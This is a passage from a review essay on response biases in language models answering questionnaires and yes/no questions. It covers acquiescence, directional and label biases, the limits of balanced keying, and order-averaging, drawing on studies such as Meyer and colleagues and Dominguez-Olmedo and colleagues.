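The estimates are rough because there are so few respondents. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval for all 56 models runs from +0.42 to +0.75. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the models as independent even though many belong to the same family. For example, it counts the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 separately. But even a correlation of +0.42 would mean that bias accounts for 71% of the differences, so models would still clearly differ from people.

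### Could the models just be misreading "not"?

If a model agrees with "I enjoy parties" and overlooks the "not" in the reverse-keyed item "I do not enjoy parties", it will appear to agree with both statements. This would look just like acquiescence, even though a reading error caused it.

When Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, the five correlations changed by only −0.03 to +0.08, so negation can't explain the result. Another of their questionnaires, on impulsiveness, has only one explicit negation in 30 items.

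This rules out one kind of misreading, but not a more general failure to understand the statements. A model that doesn't know what "I keep my cool" and "I worry about things" mean can't recognise them as opposites, and may answer both with the number it usually gives. If poor understanding were the main cause, the bias should shrink quickly as models get larger, but among the open-weight models it hardly does. The correlation between model size and bias is between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and is not significant for any trait. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

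### What happens to reliability

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 scales and tasks from a study of risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed. With the five personality traits, that makes 29 instruments, some with only forward-keyed items and others fully balanced.

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models looked highly reliable, with alphas between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and some alphas were negative. Across all 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and internal consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The keying alone therefore strongly predicts how reliable the models will look. People's answers also become somewhat less consistent when items are reversed, but they are still consistent on balanced scales.

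The result hardly depends on how the researcher asks. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its answer probabilities, and whether the answer labels ran in the usual order. Across the ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Models above and below 7.5 billion parameters gave similar results.

Meyer and colleagues found that tasks in which models make choices were, if anything, more sensitive to response bias than questionnaires in which models describe themselves. In a typical task, the model chooses between two gambles labelled A and B, one of them riskier. If B is the risky option in half the problems, a model that always picks B takes the risk half the time, and its choices depend more on the letter than on the risk.

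One of these tasks, "decisions from description", is weaker evidence than it looks. As Meyer and colleagues acknowledge, the position of the risky option coincided with whether the gambles offered gains or losses. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. A model with the same tendency would choose the same letter in both kinds of problem, and would look biased toward that letter even though its choices depended on the gambles.

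### How large is the bias?

The bias share depends on how much models differ in the trait as well as in their bias, so a share of 81–90% doesn't by itself mean that models are heavily biased. Suppose people's positions on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.6, and their biases have one of 0.23. The bias share is then 13%. For a group of models with the same spread of bias but a standard deviation of only 0.1 on the trait, the share is 84%.

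Something like this is probably part of the explanation. Developers train their models on similar text and to be helpful in similar ways, so we shouldn't expect models to differ as much as people do. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the models' estimates cluster near the midpoint on all five traits.

The way they asked may have contributed to this. Their bias shares come from items put to the models one at a time, and GPT-4 scored near the middle for Salecha and colleagues when it was given single items. Differences appear when models can see earlier items. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to open-weight models in a running conversation. Larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. However, answers in this format were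 unstable. Over 250 random orderings of the questions, a model's answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale, even for models with over 400 billion parameters.

Meyer and colleagues averaged the size of each model's bias, ignoring its direction, over the 14 instruments that have enough items of both kinds. The average was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.99. For the average human profile, it was 0.09. The instruments have different answer scales, so the ratios between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

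The absolute figures show that the models' bias is real and not just a by-product of small trait differences. The comparison with 0.09 exaggerates the gap between models and people, though. Meyer and colleagues calculated that value from the average answers of many people to remove the noise in individual answers, but averaging also removes genuine bias, because people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree cancel out. The gap is smaller when they compare models with individual people on the personality questionnaire. The proprietary models' bias matches the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, is about double the median person's on openness and extraversion, and falls somewhere in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain "outside the human range", which seems too strong for personality. The bias was larger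 on the risk instruments, averaging 0.51 across models, compared with 0.30 on personality.

Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones across all these measures combined, but on the personality questionnaire the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten models are too few to say much about why. The proprietary models may be less biased because they are more capable, or because their developers train them differently.

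To see how much the choice of items alters a profile, Meyer and colleagues scored each model once from its forward-keyed items and once from its reverse-keyed items. The two profiles are nearly the same for the average human but clearly different for most models. They report substantial gaps even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. A researcher could therefore make a model look anxious or bold by choosing items with the right keying.

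### A bias in both directions

The three models that Sühr and colleagues tested all leaned towards agreement. Among Meyer and colleagues' 56 models, some leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues therefore call this a directional response bias instead of acquiescence, and the difference in direction is one reason they doubt that sycophancy is the cause. Because opposite biases cancel out, the average across all the models could be close to zero even if every model were badly biased.

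Each model's bias is fairly stable. A model that leans towards high numbers on one questionnaire tends to do so on others, although the link between questionnaires and behavioural tasks is weaker. In that respect the bias resembles a trait. It is arguably the most consistent thing these questionnaires measure about a model, even though they are designed to measure other traits.

It's also unclear whether a model with a high $\hat b$ tends to agree or tends to choose the number 4. Reversing the answer labels on every item could distinguish the two, because only a model that favors high numbers would then appear to disagree. But Meyer and colleagues report how the reversal affected internal consistency, which doesn't distinguish between these tendencies.

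### Can the scores be valid anyway?

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), by contrast, tested 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* and concluded that some of them, with certain prompts, produce personality scores that are both reliable and valid. They gave each model 1,250 versions of the same tests and studied how that model's answers varied, whereas Meyer and colleagues studied the differences between models. The versions combined 50 short biographical descriptions (one mentions a job in an animal shelter and a favourite food of mushroom ravioli) with different instructions and answer formats.

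Serapio-García and colleagues counted a trait as valid for a model only if it met several demanding requirements. The items for the trait had to vary together, as measured by alpha and two similar statistics. Scores on the main questionnaire had to correlate with scores for the same trait on a second one, and that correlation had to be at least 0.40 higher than the correlations with scores for other traits. The main questionnaire's scores also had to correlate with related tests, 11 in all, at least as strongly as people's scores do. The evidence of validity was stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models. Personality adjectives in the prompt could also move a model's scores to a chosen level, and the change carried over to the social media posts it wrote.

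This need not contradict Meyer and colleagues, even though both teams used the same 300-item questionnaire. A single model's bias is probably much the same in most of the 1,250 versions, and a constant bias adds nothing to the variation between them. The questionnaire is also nearly balanced, so any bias that changed from version to version would lower alpha. Response bias therefore can't easily explain a high alpha, which requires the model to treat "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" as opposites while the descriptions change.

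Social desirability might explain some of it. If certain descriptions lead a model to give more flattering answers overall, scores on each trait's items will rise and fall together on both questionnaires, including the reverse-keyed ones. Requiring scores to correlate less with other traits gives some protection, because flattering answers would also make different traits correlate.

Both findings can therefore be true. Serapio-García and colleagues showed that a model can play different people consistently. Meyer and colleagues tested models without assigning them a person to play, and found little consistency apart from the bias. They consider this default behaviour more relevant to how people use models, but acknowledge that what counts as an individual is an open question when the respondent is a model.

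Even the role-playing result doesn't hold for every model. Sühr and colleagues had their three models role-play 100 people, using short descriptions from the same source, and answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. When people take this questionnaire, a standard statistical analysis sorts the items into five groups, one for each trait, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. No model's answers formed these groups, and only GPT-4's partly separated the two kinds of item. But GPT-4's alpha was 0.90 or higher, above the 0.87 for people.

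Sühr and colleagues also formally tested the five-trait structure, and it fitted all three models' answers badly. That alone is weak evidence, because people's answers to a similar questionnaire also missed the usual thresholds. Stronger evidence comes from a fuller analysis with subscales and a term for acquiescence, which brings people's answers close to an acceptable fit but never reached a solution for the models. Sühr and colleagues suggest two reasons why Serapio-García and colleagues got better results. The 300-item questionnaire may be more reliable because it's longer, or Google's PaLM models may imitate people better than the three models Sühr and colleagues tested.

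### One dimension behind many questionnaires

Personality scores may reflect something about a model even if they don't reflect the traits they are named after. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, mental health, values and wellbeing. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires had a correlation with this dimension above 0.5 or below -0.5, so tests of apparently unrelated things were largely ranking the models along the same dimension.

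Plisiecki and colleagues think this dimension partly reflects how readily a model claims to have an inner life. Many questionnaire items describe feelings or bodily sensations, and models differ in whether they will say they have them. When the prompt asked for a typical human's answers, disagreement between models fell by about 61%. Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those with the largest relative falls. This fits the explanation, because a model can describe what people feel without claiming to feel it. But asking for a typical answer would make almost any group of respondents more alike.

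Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated 300 of the items on six properties. Items more about inner life tended to correlate positively with the dimension (0.23), and items that make the respondent look good tended to correlate negatively (−0.39). Together, the six properties explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items correlated with the dimension.

Acquiescence could be part of the remainder, since the six properties didn't include an item's keying. Plisiecki and colleagues also weighted each item by how the models' answers varied, instead of scoring the questionnaires by their published keys. If models differ mainly in how readily they agree, the scores this method produces on many questionnaires will measure agreement and therefore correlate with each other.

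The items that correlate most strongly with the dimension are partly consistent with this. Models at the high end tend to agree both that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset and that they consider the people they work with to be their friends. Seven of the ten most negative correlations are with items from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, whose standard response scale runs from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that order, a negative correlation on these items also means agreement.

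But a tendency to agree can't explain why the same models tend to reject the statement that they usually remain calm when things go badly. They would reject it if they were answering based on content and their emotions were overwhelming. Acquiescence also wouldn't explain why answers to flattering items follow a different pattern from answers to unflattering ones. Checking how these models answer matched opposites across the 45 questionnaires would show how much of the dimension is agreement and how much is about inner life.

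### Do the questions make sense for a model?

An item like "I like to go to parties" assumes that the respondent has a body and a social life. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the problem is such items or the models, which may have no stable dispositions to measure. If acquiescence occurs when respondents don't know how to answer an item, as psychologists first thought, many personality items might cause it in models.

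Models often avoid answering when they can. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. Even after retrying, they got no valid answer for 13.3% of items overall, and for 37.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2. About a quarter of the extraversion items on one questionnaire went unanswered, compared with less than 3.4% of items about dominating others or enjoying cruelty.

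Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, restricted their open-weight models to the valid answers, so a model that might have declined had to pick a number. If models default to a particular number when an item doesn't apply to them, this would increase the measured bias. Nobody has tested this directly. Tosato and colleagues rewrote human-specific items to suit a language model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers were no more stable, but they measured how much answers varied, not whether models agreed with opposite statements.

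Shao and colleagues also found that each model's profile was so repeatable that they could identify the model from it, but a model that answered 4 to every item would be just as repeatable.

Most models scored high on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and low on moral disengagement, dominance and sadistic impulses. A model that agreed with everything would also agree with the cruel statements, and these models mostly don't. Models evidently do respond to an item's content when one answer is obviously better. Social desirability could produce this shared profile, while response bias produces most of the differences between models.

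Research using other material suggests that models differ in more than bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had models rate words on 14 scales, such as how moral or how pleasant each word is. After separating out what all models agreed on and each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, they found that each model's reactions to particular words accounted for between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variation, depending on the scale. Wulff also co-wrote the study of 56 models, which attributes models' personality profiles largely to bias. Word ratings aren't personality traits, though, and it is not yet known whether these differences predict how a model behaves in use.

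It is not yet known whether models released since May 2026 have the same bias on personality tests. Shao and colleagues published in September 2026, but they tested no models newer than those Meyer and colleagues tested. Researchers still rely on the questionnaires. *FATE-5* (2026), an October paper on controlling a model's Big Five traits, calls them an important tool. It recommends using several questionnaires and formats because scores vary with the wording, but this helps only if the questionnaires differ in their keying.

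## Do models favour "yes" or "no"?

On a rating scale, it can be hard to tell whether a model prefers agreement or just a particular number. Researchers who used yes-or-no questions, which seem simpler, have reported biases in both directions, sometimes for the same model. These results conflict largely because the teams compared the answers with different baselines.

### A first test with leading questions

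Braun credits Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues with the first explicit test of acquiescence in language models, in 2023. They took 176 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and reworded each to ask whether the respondent agreed with one of the two original views. One question asked whether people saw themselves more as sharers or as receivers of news on social media. The new version began "wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer of news", with "yes" and "no" as the options. An acquiescent model should choose "sharer" more often when it is the "yes" answer.

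Tjuatja and colleagues reworded survey questions to test for agreement bias, sampled 50 answers to each question from nine models, and found no consistent pattern. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 moved 1.9 percentage points towards agreement, while the 13-billion-parameter version moved 11.9 points away from it. Models further trained on human preferences reacted less to the rewording. All nine models are now several generations old.

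The phrase "wouldn't you say" also makes the answers hard to interpret. A "yes" to "Wouldn't you say this clause is valid?" can mean that the clause is valid, or that the respondent wouldn't say so. The phrase also suggests that the asker expects a "yes", so a model that gives one might be agreeing with the asker rather than the statement.

Braun asked five models about the same English legal texts using both "do you agree" and "don't you agree", which hints at a "yes". By his published counts, every model said "yes" more often to "don't you agree", by 4 to 8 percentage points.

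### Braun's case for "no"

Braun's experiment covered nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts were legal, though some tasks needed little legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. He asked each question in five forms:

- **Neutral:** "What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the options.
- **Yes/no:** "Is this clause valid?"
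- **Agree:** "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- **Negated:** "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- **Disagree:** "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Option A is the first answer in the neutral form, which is "Valid" in this example. A model that chooses it should answer "yes" to the yes/no and agree forms, and "no" to the disagree form.

In English, all five models chose A less often when the question was a yes/no question, and answers equivalent to option B rose by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that in English the models are biased towards the word "no" itself, rather than towards disagreeing. He based this on the disagree form, where "no" means agreement, because he still reported a rise in "no" for four of the five models. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

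The table shows his counts for the 3,394 English questions. The first three columns of numbers all represent the same verdict, so a consistent model would have the same number in each. The last column is calculated from his counts.

| Model | Chose A (neutral) | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "No" to "do you disagree" | Share of "yes" across both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 | 63% |
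| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 | 49% |

Braun finds more "no" answers in the disagree form because he compares answers that mean opposite things. Llama 3.1 8B said "no" 1,390 times in this form, and he compares that with the 479 times it chose B in the neutral form, an increase of 190%. But "no" in the disagree form means A, which the model chose 2,915 times in the neutral form. It therefore said "no" less than half as often as its neutral answers predict.

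A respondent who goes only by content says "yes" exactly half the time across the two questions, as on a balanced scale. GPT-4o came very close, at 49%. The other four models said "yes" 60% to 65% of the time. By these counts, no model has a clear bias towards "no".

However, the disagree counts may be mislabelled. Braun writes that he inverted them, so that a "positive" in his appendix means "no", but his main table lists the same numbers under "yes". For example, when asked whether it disagreed that a sentence was defining a term, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same reply for 1,316 of 1,337 sentences, although only about half were definitions. That reply was "yes" according to the main table but "no" according to the text.

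If the text is right, the shares of "yes" become 54%, 32%, 61%, 23% and 43%, in the order of the table, so three models would favour "no" and two would favour "yes". Under either reading, the five models don't share a bias towards "no". Braun has published the models' replies, which should show which reading is correct.

### Why did the models choose option A so often?

In the neutral form, GPT-4o chose A 2,129 times. It said "yes" to "do you agree" 1,417 times and "no" to "do you disagree" 1,476 times. These two counts nearly match, as they should, because the answers are equivalent. Both are well below the neutral count, which suggests that GPT-4o was moving away from option A in these two forms, not towards the word "no". The other four models also chose A more often in the neutral form than they gave the equivalent answer in either of the other two.

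One possible reason is position, because Braun always printed A first and, in the other forms, "Yes" before "No". A general preference for the first option would raise both the number of A answers and the share of "yes" across both questions. Four models show this combination if the main table is labelled correctly. GPT-4o doesn't, so for position to explain its answers, it would have to prefer the first option only when the options are descriptive words. An experiment would need to vary the word, its position and the verdict independently to separate these explanations.

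The labels may matter more than the position. In the second-largest task, the models decided whether a contract clause limits what a party must pay if it breaks the contract. Given the neutral options "Cap" and "Uncapped", GPT-4o answered "Cap" for 1,226 of 1,246 clauses, although exactly half contained a cap. When asked whether the clause specified a cap, it said "yes" only 214 times. It may have rarely chosen "Uncapped" because the word is an odd description of a clause that doesn't mention liability.

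In English, every model said "yes" less often than it chose A, and this task accounts for at least 72% of the drop in each model. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o said "yes" more often than they chose A.

These tasks also have correct answers, unlike questions about personality or opinion, so the models' answers can be compared with those instead of with the neutral form. Option A was correct for 49% of the English questions. In the neutral form, all the models chose it too often, for between 52% and 88% of the questions. In the plain yes/no form, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma still said "yes" too often, at 59% and 71%. The other three said it too rarely, at 37% to 38%.

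The yes/no form also made four of the five models more accurate, by 12 to 22 percentage points, and made Llama 3.3 70B about 2 points less accurate. Most of the apparent bias towards "no" therefore came from correcting a bias towards A. With an opinion question, nobody could have known which form was closer to the truth.

### Saying "yes" to bad grammar

Even when the correct answers are known, a model that favours "yes" can be hard to distinguish from one that fails to spot mistakes. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half were ungrammatical, and each model judged every sentence ten times between November 2022 and February 2023.

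When three language models were asked whether sentences were grammatical, 74.7% of their answers were "yes". The rate was 60.0% for one version of GPT-3 (davinci-002), 89.1% for its successor (davinci-003) and 75% for ChatGPT. Davinci-003 correctly judged about 95% of the grammatical sentences but only about 17% of the ungrammatical ones. Its overall accuracy, 55.6%, was no better than that of the other two models. The 80 native speakers who judged the same sentences were far better at recognising the ungrammatical ones.

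Dentella and colleagues call this a bias towards "yes". They suggest that the models may fall back on "yes" when unsure, or may have seen far more correct English than incorrect English, but they describe both ideas as speculation.

Some of the errors were easy to miss, such as a missing verb in a long sentence with one clause inside another. A model that overlooks the error will say "yes" even if it has no preference for the word. Dentella and colleagues asked only whether each sentence was grammatical. Also asking whether it was *ungrammatical* would have separated a preference for "yes" from a failure to notice errors, because a model that favours "yes" would say "yes" to both questions, while a model that misses the errors would say "no" to the second.

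### Saying "no" to headlines and dilemmas

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, did ask a question both ways, and their results point towards "no". They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which Braun also tested. The models judged 213 news headlines while playing survey respondents with given backgrounds. They said "yes" 23.2% of the time when asked whether a headline was positive, and 40.7% of the time when asked whether it was negative. Across the two questions, they said "no" 68% of the time.

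This is better evidence of a preference for a word than a single question gives, but positive and negative aren't exact opposites. A neutral headline is neither, so "no" is a reasonable answer to both questions. The prompts did say that "no" should mean the opposite sentiment, but the models may have answered the question as it would normally be understood.

The models also judged headlines more negatively when "yes" and "no" weren't available, so the word "no" can't be the only cause. They rated 39.9% of the headlines as positive on a scale from 1 to 6. The figure fell to 24.6% when the answers were the letters K and L, each of which stood for "positive" in half of the trials.

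Lu and colleagues found a similar drop with 210 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers fell on the supportive side. When they had to answer "yes" or "no", support fell to 60.7%. Support was also lower when digits replaced the words, at 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did, so a preference for the word "no" or for one of the digits can't explain the drop.

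Lu and colleagues call this a negative bias in two-option questions. But the rating scale may also have made the models look too supportive. "Completely support" was always at 10, so a model that favours high numbers, as some do on personality questionnaires, would appear to support more statements than it does. Reversing the scale would have tested this. People seem to show the opposite pattern. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which people were 13% more likely to answer "yes" when given two options than on a continuous scale.

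Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested also favoured "no" in moral dilemmas. A model's advice could therefore reverse depending on whether someone asked if they should do something or if they should refrain from it.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to small changes in how the options looked, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements don't hold, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the answers. A bias towards "no" in one set of dilemmas might also disappear if the options were presented differently.

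### The direction can flip with the question

The studies so far used different models and different tasks, so either could explain why they disagree. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested the same 16 open-weight models on two sets of questions. The models came from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), with two sizes per family and a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size.

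The first set asks about general knowledge, for example whether an iguana basks in the sun. The second describes a situation and asks about it. If Chao is making Yan's job easier, is Chao helping Yan? In both sets, the correct answer is "yes" exactly half the time. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and took the more probable one as the answer. They then calculated

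$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers} - \text{number of "no" answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

The bias score runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes". A model that answers "yes" to 65% of the questions has a bias of +0.3.

With no instructions or examples, all four model families favoured "yes" on the general knowledge questions, while MPT, Qwen and OLMo favoured "no" on the questions about situations. When the prompt included a one-line instruction and two solved examples, one with each answer, MPT switched from "yes" to "no" on general knowledge, and Falcon did the same on situations. The examples made the bias smaller in every family except MPT.

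For each combination of question set and prompt, all four models in a family favoured the same answer. This differs from what Tjuatja and colleagues found for the two sizes of Llama 2, although they measured the effect of rewording a question rather than how often a model answers "yes".

The evidence on training is also mixed. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models were less biased on average than their base versions, with reductions of 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the questions and prompt. But davinci-003 answered "yes" to ungrammatical sentences far more often than davinci-002, the model OpenAI trained further on human feedback to build it.

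Bhatt and Ivanova also argue that people's tendency to say "yes" too often has social causes. If it arose because "yes" is common in the language people hear, they reason, models that learn from language should have the same tendency, but the models don't consistently favour "yes". This conclusion seems hasty, because the text that models learn from is very different from the conversations in which children learn to answer questions.

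A bias towards one answer can also be mistaken for knowledge. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models favour "yes" or "maybe" on a set of medical research questions translated into Swedish. The bias raises their scores because "yes" is correct unusually often in this set. Newer models tend to have a weaker bias towards "yes" and therefore lower accuracy, so someone comparing only the scores might conclude that the newer models know less medicine.

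Taken together, the studies give these directions:

| Task and wording | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions reworded with "wouldn't you say" (Tjuatja and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B; Llama 2 13B | slightly towards agreement; clearly away from it |
| English legal questions, "do you agree" and "do you disagree" together (Braun) | GPT-4o; four open-weight models | almost none; "yes", if the published table is labelled correctly |
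| "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" (Dentella and colleagues) | two versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT | "yes" |
| Headlines, "positive?" and "negative?" together (Lu and colleagues) | five models, including GPT-4o | "no" |
| Value statements, two options compared with a rating (Lu and colleagues) | the same five | towards opposing, whatever the answer label |
| Moral dilemmas (Cheung and colleagues) | most models tested | "no" |
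| General knowledge, no examples (Bhatt and Ivanova) | Falcon, Qwen, MPT, OLMo | "yes" |
| Described situations, no examples (Bhatt and Ivanova) | Falcon; Qwen, MPT, OLMo | "yes"; "no" |
| Medical questions in Swedish (*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*) | many models, especially older ones | "yes" or "maybe" |

Some of these rows describe a preference for a word, others a preference for a verdict or a difference between two formats, so counting the rows for each side would be misleading. Bhatt and Ivanova's experiment is the clearest evidence that the conflict doesn't come only from differences in method, because the favoured answer changed with the questions while the models, measure and prompt stayed the same. The models in most of these studies have since been replaced, and newer ones could favour either answer.

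### Can the bias be subtracted?

In tests by Bhatt and Ivanova, models' preference for "yes" or "no" when given no question was evidently a poor guide to their preference when given one. The researchers measured the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" without a question and subtracted them from the log probabilities for each real question, a correction that would work if the preference were fixed. On average, this overcorrected in three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, turning a bias towards one answer into a bias towards the other. In the fourth, it removed only about 56% of the bias.

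Their second method measures the bias on the questions themselves. They calculated the average gap between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 80% of a question set and subtracted it from the other 20%, repeating this until every question had been in the smaller group once. This removed nearly all of the bias and raised accuracy by about 1% to 7% relative to the original.

The second method works because the researchers knew that half the answers should be "yes". In an opinion survey, nobody knows what that share should be. If a model answers "yes" to 70% of the questions, it may favour the word, or it may agree with 70% of what the survey proposes. Subtracting the average would remove any real agreement along with the bias. Balanced keys avoid this problem because they don't require the researcher to know the right share.

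## What is left of survey answers once order and label effects are averaged out?

Researchers can cancel a model's preference for a position or a letter by asking the same question with the answer options in every possible order and averaging the results, just as balanced keys cancel a habit of agreeing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) did this for 43 models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. For many of them, the averaged answers were split almost evenly between the options, whatever the question.

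### The census experiment

The 25 multiple-choice questions came from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and cover topics such as sex, health insurance, education, employment and income. The Bureau has published answers for about 3.2 million people. The models included base ones such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and instruction-tuned ones such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4.

Each option had a letter, and the prompt ended with "Answer:". From the probabilities of the letters, scaled to add up to 1, the researchers got a distribution for each question, for example 60% "male" and 40% "female", which they could compare with the census. To measure how evenly a distribution is spread over $k$ options, they used normalised entropy:

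$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if every option has the same probability.

The entropy of people's answers varies a lot between these questions. The population splits almost evenly on sex, while most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. But a given model's entropy was much the same for both questions. Among base models, entropy depended mainly on model size, with larger models giving more even answers on every question. The researchers therefore suspected that the models were responding to something other than the questions' content.

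They tested for a preference for the letter A, which they call A-bias. They shuffled the options, kept the letters in alphabetical order and calculated

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of "A" over all orders. On a question with two options, a model that always answers "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning made little difference. With GPT-2, reversing "male" and "female" could turn an apparent population of mostly one sex into one of mostly the other.

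Because "A" always came first in this test, A-bias could be a preference for the letter or for the first position. In a follow-up with five families of base models, the researchers shuffled letters and positions separately. Both affected answers on most questions, but the letter did so more often. Position bias became less common in larger models, while label bias remained common at every size.

Models may favour the label "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", another common first word, small models favoured "I". Using letters with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, made label bias somewhat less common but position bias stronger.

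### What averaging leaves

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call a model's average answer distribution over all orders of the options its adjusted response. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to whichever option comes first. With "yes" first, "yes" gets 80% and "no" gets 20%, which has an entropy of 0.72. With "no" first, the percentages swap. The adjusted response is 50% for each, with an entropy of 1.

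After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of their size. The instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were generally more even than the census. Moving away from an even split didn't consistently bring them closer to the census. Tuning clearly reduced their distance from the census only among the largest models. GPT-4's answers resembled people's the most, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

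That figure depends partly on how the researchers measured distance. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a model gives a sizeable probability to an answer that few people choose. Suppose 95% of people answer "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 75%. The model is 20 percentage points from the people and 25 from an even split, but its divergence from the people is larger (0.32 bits, compared with 0.19 from the even split). A different measure might therefore have placed GPT-4 closer to people. The general finding doesn't depend on this choice, though, because the open models were also closer to an even split than to any group of people when a different measure was used on opinion surveys.

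The researchers also had each model fill in the whole census questionnaire many times, with its earlier answers in the prompt. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these questionnaires from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without the adjustment. Guessing would be right half the time, so the two sets of questionnaires overlap by at most about a fifth.

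### Why a flat average is hard to interpret

Averaging can't make answers look more decided than they were. The entropy of the average is at least as high as the average entropy in the separate orders, and the two are equal only if the model gives the same distribution in every order. A flat average can therefore come from very different behaviour. In this table, three invented models answer two yes-or-no questions, and each percentage is the probability of "yes":

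| Model | Question 1 ("yes" first; "no" first) | Question 2 ("yes" first; "no" first) | Average | Entropy in each order | Choice of first option overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position habit | 80%; 20% | 80%; 20% | 50% | 0.72 | 80% |
| Indifference | 50%; 50% | 50%; 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Firm answers that flip | 99%; 1% | 1%; 99% | 50% | 0.08 | 50% |

The last model always picks the first option on question 1 and the second option on question 2. It has no general preference for a position, but its answers still depend on the order.

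A researcher who reports only the average can't tell these models apart. The entropy within each single order identifies the indifferent model. To separate the other two, the researcher must count how often each position wins across many questions.

In the census experiment, the reason for the flat averages probably depends on the model's size. Small base models had strong A-bias, so their flat averages largely reflect that bias. The larger base models often gave nearly even answers before any averaging, which looks more like indifference between the options.

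An average near 50% can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would favour "yes" by odds of 3 to 1 (75%) without any position effect, and that putting an option first multiplies its odds by 20 while putting it second divides them by 20. The odds of "yes" are then 60 to 1 (98%) when it comes first and 3 to 20 (13%) when it comes second. The average is 56%, with an entropy of 0.99, which looks like indifference.

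Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives exactly 3 to 1 in this example, but this method works only if the position effect is equally strong in both orders. The example still shows that an adjusted entropy near 1 doesn't prove that a model has no preference, especially if its position bias is strong.

Because knowledge tests have known right answers, they can show that a model's answers still depend on content despite a strong position effect. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) gave two small Qwen models 1,200 four-option questions, with the options in eight different orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer in at least one order on 77% of the questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 55%. Averaging over four orders raised their accuracy by 5.3 and 3.8 percentage points, respectively.

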